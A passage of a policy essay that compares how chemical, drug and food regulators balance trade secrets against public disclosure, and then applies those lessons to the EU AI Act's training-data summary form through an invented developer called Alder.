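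Companies worry most about losing a valuable secret by accident. A company may have merged or changed its name since 2016, and the employee who filed the claim may have left without passing on the password. EPA notifies companies directly as well as publishing the lists, and it lets a successor company explain its connection to the original one. These measures reduce the risk, but a company that misses both the notice and the list can still lose protection for information that deserved it. EPA's review statistics end in April 2025, so they include no renewals.

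### Lawsuits over what EPA withholds

*Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin*, a case that began in 2020, concerns whether EPA follows its own disclosure rules. Five non-profit groups had requested the public files on hundreds of premanufacture notices and complained that documents were missing or too heavily redacted. According to Keller and Heckman's *CBI in the Crosshairs* (2026), the groups also allege that EPA announces new notices late, does not put the files online and withholds information contained in health and safety studies, including safety data sheets.

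In December 2025, the court ordered EPA to give the groups 84 unredacted notices, under a protective order that requires them to keep the contents confidential. The chemical company Arkema, which had submitted some of the notices, sued in March 2026 to stop the disclosure. It argued that the disclosure was too broad, that the protective order was too weak and that section 14 did not authorise the release. EPA asked for a delay, and Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026) reports that the court moved the deadline from 23 March to 22 May so the parties could try to resolve Arkema's concerns. Companies have fought compelled disclosure before, notably in the pesticide-data case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*.

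Bergeson (2026), a lawyer who specialises in chemical regulation, sets out the industry's objections in *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy*. She argues that EPA negotiated the protective order with the groups while most of the affected companies probably did not know about the case. She also objects that the order is less strict than EPA's own security measures and offers no commercially satisfactory remedy if someone leaks a secret by mistake. Finally, she asks why the groups need entire notices when much of the confidential material seems unrelated to their claims.

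That last objection is strong. To decide whether EPA has wrongly blacked out a health study, someone outside the agency has to read the hidden text, but they may not need to read how the company makes the chemical. A narrower order could apply only to the disputed passages and leave the rest redacted.

In another case, a company wants more secrecy than EPA will give. Farella Braun + Martel's *Industrial Company Files Action Challenging EPA Disclosure of Confidential Business Information* describes a suit that Inhance Technologies filed in April 2025 to stop EPA from releasing test data that the company calls highly confidential. Two campaign groups had requested information about PFAS, a family of fluorinated chemicals, in plastic containers that Inhance treats with fluorine.

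### Whether to name the molecule

Chemical companies have a good reason to keep a new molecule's name secret, because an exact chemical name describes the molecule's structure. A rival that learns the name knows what to make, and may be able to work out how to make it, without paying for the research that discovered it. Bergeson calls a premanufacture notice "essentially the blueprint for a new chemical innovation".

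The two sides have long disagreed about whether a chemical's name should stay secret even in a health and safety study. Beveridge & Diamond (2018) argue that TSCA as a whole consistently aims to protect chemical identities, and that the public needs to know about a chemical's effects rather than trade secrets. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law organisation, had objected to a similar argument from the industry's trade association, saying that it replaced the act's plain words with a balancing of interests.

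The act's wording mostly, but not entirely, supports Earthjustice's argument. For health and safety studies, the act protects formulas and molecular structures that disclose a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. Commercial value alone does not protect a structure. Protection therefore depends largely on how easily a chemist could infer the process from the molecule, which varies by chemical.

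Secrecy also hinders science. A toxicologist who knows only that a paint contains an "alkyl benzoate" cannot tell which of many molecules to buy and test, look up in earlier research, or search for in blood or river water. She can read the company's study of the chemical's effects, but she cannot repeat it. A filing number does not help her, although it can be enough for a lawsuit. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) describes an August 2026 suit over two semiconductor chemicals and identifies them only as P-26-0045 and P-26-0029. According to Earthjustice, EPA approved both despite identifying possible risks of cancer, neurological harm and sudden death, and said that it lacked the information to calculate those risks.

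The industry's case for secrecy is strongest before a product goes on sale, because competitors can't yet buy it and try to identify the molecule. If competitors can do this easily once it is on sale, secrecy does little to protect the company but still keeps the name from patients and researchers. EDF's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Public's Right to Know about Chemicals in Use* reports an earlier ruling that EPA was wrong not to make companies show that their chemicals' identities could not be reverse-engineered. Applied strictly, that requirement would remove the weakest secrecy claims, but companies could still withhold the names that independent scientists are least able to discover for themselves.

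Congress could let qualified researchers see those names on the terms it already sets for doctors, which require a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement. A toxicologist could then test the right molecule and warn EPA if she found a hazard. But if she could not name the molecule in her published results, other scientists still could not check them.

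## Drug law, where the regulator sees everything and trial reports are released

Outside scientists can check much more under drug law than under chemical law. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show a regulator its trial results and its manufacturing process. In Europe and Canada, the regulator then publishes most of the company's trial reports but keeps the manufacturing process secret. The law limits the damage to the company by stopping rivals from using its trials to get their own copies approved.

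### Why rivals can read the trials but not use them

An application for approval describes how the company makes the drug, including the ingredients, equipment and quality checks. It also contains a clinical study report for each trial. This is the company's full account of the trial, including the protocol (the plan written in advance), statistical methods and results, and can run to thousands of pages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also receives datasets of individual patient records and can rerun the company's analyses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses most new medicines for the EU, has usually worked from the reports and asked for patient records when it needed them.

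Trials account for much of the cost of a new drug, and a company that makes a generic copy does not repeat them. It shows that its pill delivers the same active ingredient into the blood in the same amount and at the same speed. It relies on the trials of the originator, the company that developed the drug, for evidence that the ingredient is safe and works. Data exclusivity, which runs separately from patents, bars rivals from relying on those trials for a fixed period. In the United States, the period is five years for a new active ingredient, or four if the rival challenges a patent, and 12 years for biological medicines such as antibodies. EU law has long given new medicines eight years before a generic maker can apply for approval and at least two more before it can sell.

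Suppose a company spends $300 million on trials of a heart drug, and the regulator publishes the reports soon after approval. A rival can then read which dose worked and how many patients fainted, but it cannot rely on those trials to sell a copy until the originator's exclusivity ends. To enter the market sooner, it has to pay for its own trials. The originator's $300 million mainly bought permission to sell, which a rival does not get from the published reports.

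The General Court (2018), the lower of the EU's two main courts, considered the trial report for Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It reasoned that a competitor that used most of the report would still have to run its own studies and develop its own product. Translarna also had ten years of market exclusivity, a stronger protection for rare-disease drugs that usually keeps similar medicines off the market even if their makers have run their own trials.

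Exclusivity blocks only one use of the data. A rival can still learn from a published report which patients to recruit and which measurements to avoid. Exclusivity also depends on a regulator that decides who may sell. Language model developers do not need an agency to approve their training data. If Alder, the invented developer, published its exact data mixture, a rival could copy it the next day without anyone's approval. A data mixture more closely resembles the manufacturing file, which drug regulators keep secret. A trial report is closer to the results of a bias or safety audit, since it shows how well the product works without explaining how to make it.

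### What FDA publishes

FDA's regulations bar it from revealing that an unapproved application exists unless the company has already made this public. After approval, the agency publishes its own scientists' reviews of the evidence, with some passages redacted. Manufacturing methods and exact formulas stay secret. Full study reports are hard to get, so outsiders have mostly worked from the reviews. By statute, FDA should release safety and effectiveness data on request once the law would allow a generic copy, unless the company shows "extraordinary circumstances". In 2018 FDA began a pilot programme to publish parts of study reports with the companies' consent. It did so for only one drug, the prostate-cancer treatment Erleada, and ended the pilot two years later.

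The reviews can omit the data that matter most. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* requested everything FDA could release under the Freedom of Information Act on the approval trials of six antidepressants. The documents left out the average change in patients' scores for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. Data for four of those trials were available on a company's website.

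When the FDA turns a drug down, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the problems. The FDA long treated these letters as confidential, so companies could describe them as they liked. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The press releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA gave, or about 14 per cent. Seven of the letters reported a higher death rate among treated patients, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned it.

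FDA began publishing its complete response letters in July 2025. The first batch of more than 200 changed little, because it covered only drugs that FDA had later approved and most of the letters were already public, as Eglovitch (2025) noted in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. In September, FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, called this a significant policy change, since the public had never had access to such letters for unapproved drugs.

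In April 2026 a law firm petitioned FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports that the firm examined 127 letters about unapproved drugs and found at least 36 that revealed an application nobody had publicly acknowledged. It also found four that exposed detailed, competitively sensitive clinical information. The firm argues in the petition that releasing the letters breaks several laws and that releasing a trade secret would be an unconstitutional taking of property. FDA had said that the letters would help other companies "avoid blind alleys", which the firm treats as an admission that competitors benefit from work they did not pay for.

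They probably do, but a competitor that avoids a hopeless trial also spares the patients who would have enrolled in it. The petition's formal request is much narrower than its arguments. It asks FDA to warn a company before publishing and give the company a chance to object, as the agency already does when someone requests confidential records. Advance warning would catch some mistakes, though Dickos and Butler doubt the petition's claim that it would save FDA work.

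FDA paused the releases after the petition. Fierce Biotech reports that the agency confirmed the pause in July 2026 and published 14 new letters within days. It also planned a rule to give proactive release a firmer basis, according to RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory staff. In October, FDA committed in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) to being as forthcoming as possible about the science behind its decisions. By 12 November the releases appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Someone has to read and redact every letter, and Scott Gottlieb, who ran FDA from 2017 to 2019 and decided against publishing the letters, later wrote that the issue was "never industry objections; it was FDA resources".

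### How Europe and Canada publish trial reports

EMA goes further than FDA by publishing the companies' own reports. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, EMA first sends the company a list of the documents it expects. The company returns them with its proposed redactions marked but the text still legible. It must give a written reason for each commercial redaction and explain how it has concealed patients' identities. EMA then accepts or rejects the commercial redactions one by one, and the company supplies a final version for EMA's website. EMA must publish the reports within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on the drug, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Readers must log in and accept terms that forbid them to identify patients or use the reports to get a drug approved. The policy does not cover patient-level datasets.

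EMA has struggled to keep publishing trial reports. Its *Clinical data publication* explains that it suspended publication for everything except Covid-19 medicines and resumed it for new active substances that received an opinion from September 2023 onwards. At a November 2024 webinar, Quigley (2024) set out a wider scope in *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit*, and Kirkegaard (2025) reports that it has applied since April 2025. The wider scope covers all new applications, including refused and withdrawn ones, as well as new forms of existing drugs and major changes such as a new use. Generics, biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) and hybrids (altered versions of existing drugs) are exempt. LexBlog says that these applications usually contain little clinical data, and that few people looked at it when EMA published it.

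Since 2019, Health Canada has published trial reports for drugs and medical devices. Under Canadian regulations, clinical information in an application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada makes its final decision, whether it approves or refuses the product. The exceptions are information that the company did not use to support its proposed use of the product, and tests or methods that only the company uses. Under US chemical law, by contrast, a company can keep renewing a confidentiality claim. A company applying in both Canada and Europe has to redact much the same reports for each agency, and EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (Policy 0070) Step 2* (2024) lists a session on sharing this work with Health Canada.

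| | FDA | EMA | Health Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents published | The agency's own reviews | The company's trial reports and summaries | The company's trial reports and summaries |
| Refused drugs | Rejection letters, on and off since 2025 | Covered | Covered |
| Who proposes redactions | The agency | The company | The company |
| Patient-level datasets | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
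| Manufacturing details | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

### What a company must prove in Europe

People in the EU can also request documents that EMA has not published. In July 2015 a pharmaceutical company asked for the report on Translarna's main trial. The drug's maker, PTC Therapeutics, wanted to keep the whole report confidential and refused to mark particular passages, so EMA chose the redactions itself. It removed discussions with FDA about the trial's design, batch numbers, materials and equipment, exploratory tests, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, and dates that could identify patients. PTC sued over EMA's decision to release the rest.

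PTC argued that the report would give competitors a "road map" to approval. The General Court answered that PTC had not shown anything new in its methods, which followed official guidelines and drew on widely available know-how. PTC also argued that the whole report was worth more than its separate parts, so EMA should protect all of it even though some of its contents were already public. A developer might make the same argument about a list of public websites. The court did not rule out this kind of argument, but found PTC's version too vague because the company had not explained what harm the combination would cause.

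PTC appealed, as did MSD Animal Health, which wanted to keep toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine confidential. The court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, sided with the industry and recommended that the court treat trial data as confidential by default (Kelly and Ewert, 2019, *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*). In January 2020 the judges rejected both appeals.

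The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises both judgments. An agency may presume that a category of documents is confidential, but it can always examine each document instead. The Court of Justice's position is slightly narrower than the General Court's ruling that no general presumption covers trial reports. A company that objects to release must identify the passages and explain, before the agency decides, how disclosing them would harm it in a specific and reasonably foreseeable way. A general warning about misuse is not enough. PTC and MSD submitted witness statements after the agency had decided, and the judges held that these came too late.

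European companies thus have to show that disclosure would harm them, a requirement that the US Supreme Court removed for American companies under FOIA in *Argus Leader*. The General Court also held that an agency can't refuse a request for documents because of the work needed to redact them. That ruling applies to documents people request, and EMA suspended its programme of publishing documents without a request largely because of the workload.

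### What reviews, full reports and patient records revealed

Three investigations show what outsiders could learn from trial information at successive levels of detail. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and four colleagues compared FDA's reviews of antidepressants with medical journal articles. They started from the reviews because companies must tell FDA about all the trials they run to win approval, whatever the results. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the reviews covered 12 drugs, 74 trials and 12,564 patients. For each trial, the team looked for a matching article and compared its conclusion with FDA's.

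According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, and only three were reported accurately. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, whereas FDA's figure was 51 per cent. The drugs did beat placebo in FDA's data, but the articles made their average effect look 32 per cent larger.

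The problem extended beyond antidepressants. Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, made a similar comparison for all the new drugs that FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. They found published articles for 128 of 164 efficacy trials, and trials with favourable results were more likely to be published. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the antidepressant study for four newer drugs and found that journal articles still overstated their effect, but by about half as much as for the older ones.

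FDA's reviews were enough to expose missing trials, but judging the flu drug Tamiflu required the companies' own study reports. Governments had stockpiled the drug for a pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Much of the case for stockpiling rested on a 2003 article that pooled ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche, and concluded that Tamiflu more than halved hospital admissions. Eight of the ten had never appeared in full in a journal. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, relied on the article until a Japanese paediatrician pointed out the unpublished trials in 2009. It then took Cochrane's reviewers more than four years to obtain the study reports from EMA and the companies.

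Jefferson and colleagues published the resulting review in 2014. They ignored journal articles and worked from 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. The Tamiflu analysis covered 20 trials and 9,623 people. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and the reviewers found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. About one patient in 22 vomited because of it. Tamiflu appeared to reduce pneumonia, but the study reports showed that this rested largely on what patients told the trial staff. The effect was not statistically significant in trials that used a more detailed form for recording pneumonia, and journal articles do not normally include those forms.

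The dispute continued in 2015, when Dobson and colleagues, with funding from Roche, analysed the records of 4,328 adults in nine Tamiflu trials. Among people with confirmed flu, 0.6 per cent of those taking the drug went into hospital, compared with 1.7 per cent of those on placebo. The Cochrane team had counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have flu. Its approach suits a doctor who prescribes before a test result arrives, while Dobson's shows the drug's effect on people who are infected.

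Study 329 shows what even a full study report can leave out. In this 1990s trial, the company that is now GSK assigned 275 adolescents with depression to eight weeks of the antidepressant paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo. A 2001 article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". In 2015 Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. They used the study report, the patient data and the forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress, which GSK let them read only through a secure remote connection.

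On the trial's main depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and the differences were not statistically significant. The article based its claim of success on measures that the protocol did not specify. The count of harms was higher in sources closer to the patient records. The article listed 265 adverse events on paroxetine, GSK's study report listed 338, and the reanalysis found 481. The article reported suicidal thoughts or self-harm in five patients on paroxetine, and the reanalysis found eleven.

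Labelling is part of the explanation. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes that companies had recorded suicidal thoughts and even suicide attempts on antidepressants under headings such as "emotional lability". The published tables would show only that heading, so a reader would need the patient's form to see what had happened. The forms ran to about 77,000 pages, and the team needed roughly a thousand hours to examine those of a third of the patients.

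### Objections to releasing the data

Patients could be harmed if someone recognised them in a published report. EMA's and Health Canada's guidance lets companies publish if the estimated chance of identifying a patient is no more than 9 per cent. Branson and colleagues (2020) tested this protection by trying to identify 500 American patients from the disguised report of an eye-drop trial. They found six suspected, low-confidence matches, each of which took about 24 hours of work. The result is reassuring for a common treatment, but less so for a drug like Translarna, whose patients are few and often belong to the same support groups.

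Companies also fear foreign competitors, because European data exclusivity does not apply abroad. If another country accepted a published European report as evidence, a rival could win approval there without running any trials. PTC raised this danger, but the General Court found that the company had offered no specific evidence of it. The court added that the redactions would make such an application harder, and that withholding every study because of other countries' rules would deprive Europeans of their right to see them. Under that last reasoning, a company might have to accept some lost sales abroad. EMA's terms of use forbid such applications, but the agency takes no responsibility for whether readers comply.

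Finally, a careless or biased reanalysis by an outsider could frighten patients away from a useful drug. Some of the researchers who reanalysed Study 329 had been expert witnesses in lawsuits over paroxetine, and several of the researchers who wrote the original article rejected the reanalysis's conclusions. There is little evidence about how often reanalyses mislead. Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) searched the literature and found only 37 reanalyses of trial data, and 13 of them reached a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. Only five came from entirely independent teams. A different conclusion may also correct a mistake, as Study 329 suggests. Le Noury's team published its methods along with its results, so GSK, which still has all the patient records, can check every event the team recoded. Outsiders could not check the 2001 article in this way until GSK opened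 its files.

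## Food law, where ingredients are listed but recipes are not

Food companies disclose less to their regulator than drug companies do, but more to their customers. A company doesn't have to file a recipe with FDA before selling a biscuit. US law requires the packet to list the ingredients and their order, but protects the recipe by not requiring the amounts.

### What a label must list

A US manufacturer lists ingredients by their common names, in descending order of weight. Ingredients that each make up 2 per cent or less of the product can go at the end in any order, after a phrase such as "contains 2% or less of". The manufacturer can also use collective names. "Spices" may cover any number of spices, and "natural flavor" may cover dozens of substances extracted from plants, meat, fish, eggs or milk, if their main purpose is to add flavour rather than nourishment.

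A list that ranks ingredients without giving amounts can hide how little of an ingredient a product contains. Coca-Cola once sold a "Pomegranate Blueberry" juice blend that was 99.4 per cent apple and grape juice and 0.3 per cent pomegranate. Shoppers could see from the list that apple and grape came first, but not whether pomegranate made up a fifth of the bottle or less than a hundredth. The EU requires makers to state the percentage of any ingredient they emphasise in a product's name or pictures, such as the strawberries in a strawberry yogurt, but lets them keep the other amounts secret.

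### What three readers learn from a can of Coca-Cola

Coca-Cola's flavouring is probably the best-known trade secret in the world, but the company still has to print an ingredient list. The list on a US can is carbonated water, high fructose corn syrup, caramel color, phosphoric acid, natural flavors, and caffeine. The nutrition panel lists 39 grams of sugar per 12-ounce can, and the company says the can contains 34 milligrams of caffeine.

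A rival learns from the label how sweet to make its cola and which acid to use. It can also work out limits on the weight of the secret flavourings. The label lists them before caffeine, so together they weigh at least 34 milligrams, or about 0.01 per cent of the drink. It lists them after phosphoric acid, so they weigh no more than the acid, which a laboratory can measure. But the rival does not learn which flavourings the company uses or in what proportions.

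A consumer can use the label to compare the drink's sugar content with that of other drinks and to avoid caffeine, but she cannot find out what the natural flavours came from, which may matter if she is a vegetarian.

A toxicologist can look up caffeine and phosphoric acid in the scientific literature. "Caramel color" is less helpful, because there are four types and only some contain 4-MEI, a by-product that caused lung tumours in mice. The label does not have to give the type, but she can buy a can and test for 4-MEI. The flavours are harder to identify. The flavour industry association publishes a list of more than 2,500 substances that its experts consider safe, so she knows many of the candidates but not which are in the can. She is still better off than a toxicologist studying a secret industrial chemical, who may not know which product to buy.

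### When an allergen overrides a secret flavouring

Because the can has no "Contains" statement, a customer with a milk allergy can infer that the natural flavours include no milk protein. Since 2006, US manufacturers have had to name eight major allergens: milk, eggs, fish, shellfish such as shrimp, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat and soybeans. Congress added sesame from January 2023. Manufacturers must name an allergen even when it is in a flavouring, a colouring or a trace additive that they could otherwise leave off the list. A company can comply by writing "natural flavor (milk)" and keep the rest of the flavouring secret.

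This override follows a principle that could work elsewhere, which is that when a known hazard is specific, companies must give up secrecy only for that item. A person with a milk allergy needs to know only whether the food contains milk, and a rival gains almost nothing from that fact.

However, the override protects only people whose hazard is already on the list. Until 2023, US companies could include sesame under "spices" or "natural flavor" without naming it. They can still do this with mustard, which the EU requires companies to declare. The list also doesn't protect people from ingredients whose dangers nobody has discovered yet. Finding those dangers requires someone to examine the safety evidence, and US food law often leaves that to the company.

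### Ingredients that FDA never hears about

In 1958, Congress required food additives to have FDA approval but exempted substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). A substance can qualify through scientific evidence or through common use in food before 1958 (Hahn, Fawell and Hannah, 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement*). Vinegar, for example, does not need approval. But a company may also decide for itself that a newly invented ingredient qualifies, without telling FDA. Since the late 1990s, companies have been able to send FDA a notice with their evidence. If the agency finds no problem, it replies that it has "no questions".

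Neltner and Maffini (2014), writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on the market through undisclosed GRAS decisions. The true number was probably higher, because they could find only chemicals that had left some public trace. Even the disclosed decisions lacked independence. Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined 451 company notices to FDA. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety assessment in 22 per cent of them, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13 per cent, and an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant in the rest.

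These figures show who judged the ingredients but don't measure how many were dangerous. FDA's evidence of harm comes from particular cases. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) lists several, including caffeinated alcoholic drinks and tara flour, in which the agency learned of a potentially unsafe or unlawful use only after products were on sale or people had reported harm. Tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree, was in a frozen lentil dish that the company Daily Harvest recalled in 2022 after hundreds of customers reported falling ill. FDA concluded in 2024 that the flour did not meet the GRAS standard.

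Secrecy from the regulator is much harder to defend than secrecy from the public. Coca-Cola hides its flavouring from people who might copy it, but FDA doesn't compete with Coca-Cola. Chemical companies must at least tell EPA what a new molecule is before they make it. When a company doesn't disclose a GRAS ingredient to FDA, the ingredient's name may appear on the packet even though FDA has never seen the evidence that it is safe.

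Secret evidence is also hard to reconcile with the legal standard, because experts cannot generally recognise that an ingredient is safe if they cannot see the data showing it. A company can keep its manufacturing process secret without this problem, but relying mainly on unpublished tests weakens its claim that an ingredient is generally recognised as safe.

### The reform announced in 2025

In March 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told FDA to explore making GRAS notices compulsory. The agency published a proposed rule in August 2026 and is taking comments until 9 December 2026. The proposal treats new ingredients and those already on sale very differently.

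| | New ingredient | Ingredient already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| What the company files | A full notice with its reasons and evidence | The ingredient's name and uses, and proof of earlier sale |
| When the duty applies | 18 months after the rule takes effect | Within one year after the rule takes effect |
| FDA's review | Up to 405 days, including extensions | Only if FDA decides to look further |
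| What the public sees | The notice without its confidential parts, and FDA's response | The basic facts, on a public list |

The second column describes a shortcut that companies can use instead of filing a full notice. Several groups of ingredients need neither the shortcut nor the notice, including those that already have a "no questions" letter. The flavour industry's own safety decisions do not by themselves exempt a substance, so many substances labelled only as "natural flavor" would appear on FDA's list for the first time. The list would not show which products contain them, and recipes would stay secret.

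Under the proposal's full procedure, a company whose safety data are not public would also have to explain how experts could generally recognise the ingredient as safe without seeing the data. As Hahn and colleagues describe it, FDA would publish everything in a notice except the parts identified as exempt from disclosure. A company that forgot to mark a trade secret could therefore lose its protection.

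Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. A company could start selling an ingredient before sending its notice and keep selling it during the review. According to Covington, FDA accepts that it has no power to require approval for GRAS ingredients, and does not propose that failing to notify would by itself make a food illegal. It would consider the failure when choosing which ingredients to review. A company with weak evidence might risk being chosen for review rather than submit that evidence.

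A list of names and uses would be an improvement, because FDA cannot investigate an ingredient it has never heard of. The consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026) objects that FDA still won't have the full picture of the safety of chemicals already in food. The objection is fair, since companies using the shortcut can leave out their safety evidence. But asking for full evidence on everything at once could overwhelm the agency. Zimmerman (2026), in *RFK Jr's food policy priorities need more resources to implement*, reports that Heidi Overton, the nominee to run FDA, said the agency needs more support even to carry out the present plan.

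The rule may also fail in court. In Morrison Foerster's *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure* (2026), Brian Sylvester, a partner at the firm, noted that FDA used to say it lacked the authority to require notices and predicted that parts of the proposal may not survive.

New York's legislature passed a bill that went further and, according to CSPI, would have given the state's regulators and the public the safety evidence behind GRAS ingredients already in food. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, and *Hochul vetoes food additives bill, and Kelles vows to bring it back* (2026) reports that its Assembly sponsor, Anna Kelles, plans to reintroduce it.

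### Whether labels change what people eat

The best evidence that labels work comes from trans fat, an industrial fat that raises the risk of heart disease. US manufacturers have had to state the amount per serving since January 2006. Vesper and colleagues (2012), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that trans-fat levels in the blood of white American adults were 58 per cent lower in 2009 than in 2000. The drop wasn't due to labels alone, because New York and other cities restricted trans fat in restaurants during the same years and the fat got a lot of bad publicity.

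Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies of food labelling from several countries. Labels cut the calories people consumed by 6.6 per cent and their total fat by 10.6 per cent. Manufacturers also cut the trans fat in their products by 64.3 per cent, although only three studies measured this. They cut salt by 8.9 per cent, but the review found no significant change in sugar or saturated fat. Labelling can therefore help people who never read the label, by giving companies a reason to change the product. But that seems to depend on the ingredient, and trans fat was an unusually easy case because it had a bad reputation and manufacturers could replace it with other fats.

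Companies could still list trans fat as "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram. In 2015, FDA went beyond disclosure and decided that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were no longer generally recognized as safe.

Labels also have to be accurate, but US regulators rarely check them. Shen and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, report that FDA sampled products at random in 1994 and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat labels, then stopped verifying labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

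Consumers have no general right to sue under federal food-labelling law, though some sue under state law. Competitors can sue over misleading claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over Coca-Cola's pomegranate blend. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, but a jury sided with Coca-Cola in 2016.

Sesame labeling shows how a disclosure rule can backfire even when the labels are accurate. A bakery that makes sesame buns and plain buns on the same equipment has to clean it thoroughly to keep traces of sesame out of the plain ones. When the sesame rule took effect, some bakeries and restaurant chains instead added a little sesame flour to products that had never contained it and listed it on the label. This was legal, cost almost nothing compared with cleaning, and avoided the risk of leaving sesame off the label of a product that contained traces of it. People with sesame allergies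 got clearer labels but fewer foods they could eat.

AI developers face a similar incentive. Alder, the invented developer, takes little risk by stating that its data "may include" personal information and copyrighted works, even if it has removed most of them. If every developer writes the same sentence, customers cannot use it to choose between models.

### Dataset summaries as nutrition labels

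Holland and colleagues (2018) proposed a "Dataset Nutrition Label" to help data scientists spot problems in a dataset before they train a model on it. Advocates of public training-data summaries have since borrowed the comparison. The comparison is a good argument for a standard form, because shoppers can compare two cereals only if both makers report the same things in the same units. Food labels also show that a company can name its ingredients without giving away the recipe, and that disclosure can change what producers do even if few customers read it.

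But a food packet carries two kinds of disclosure, which the comparison with AI tends to merge. The ingredient list describes what went in, and the nutrition panel describes the finished product. A dataset summary is like an ingredient list. The closest thing an AI model has to a nutrition panel is a set of test results, such as how often it gives worse answers to Swahili speakers. Knowing that Alder's web text contains very little Swahili is a reason to run that test, but it does not predict the result the way grams of trans fat help predict the risk of heart disease.

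A false dataset summary is also harder to catch than a false food label, so the comparison makes checking sound easier than it is. Regulators let many wrong food labels through even though a laboratory can buy a biscuit and measure its fat, whereas questioning a model cannot confirm what it was trained on.

The allergen rule may be a better precedent than the nutrition panel. A developer could keep its data mixture secret but still have to declare particular items known to cause problems, such as test questions. If the training data contained the ZebraLogic puzzles, for example, the developer would have to say so beside its ZebraLogic score. Customers would then know to distrust the score, and competitors would learn very little about how to build the model.

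## What the EU and California require about training data

The EU and California both require developers to publish certain facts about their training data and let them withhold the rest from the public. The EU, unlike California, also lets its regulator demand more information in confidence.

### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even for free, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. Developers must use a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The summary covers every stage of training and all kinds of data, whether or not anyone owns the data. It need not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also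 learns from them.

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and the European Commission lets them leave gaps if they cannot find the information or if retrieving it would take disproportionate work. They must state and justify each gap. A developer that keeps training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it significantly.

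The form starts with the size of the data, for which the developer ticks a band.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

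These bands are so broad that Alder, with 10 trillion tokens, would tick the same box as a developer with 2 billion, or 5,000 times fewer. The figures also cover only the data left after filtering, so they don't show how much a developer removed.

The developer then describes the types of content and the languages, with a focus on the EU's official ones. Alder could write that its text is mostly English with some Swahili, without giving percentages. Alder would have to mention regional or demographic characteristics only if the information was readily available and Alder found it relevant and practicable to include.

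The longest part of the form deals with each source separately.

| Source | What the developer must disclose | What Alder might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the rest | The name of a code collection it downloaded |
| Data licensed from copyright owners | Whether it has any, and of what type | "Yes. Text." |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description | "None." |
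| Scraped websites | The crawlers and how they behave, dates, types of site, most-scraped domains | Its crawler's name, January 2024 to March 2026, and 3 million domains |
| User data | Whether it used chats or data from its other services, and which services | "Yes", for its chatbot |
| Machine-generated data | Whether it used any, of what type, and which models produced it | "Yes. Text", and the models |
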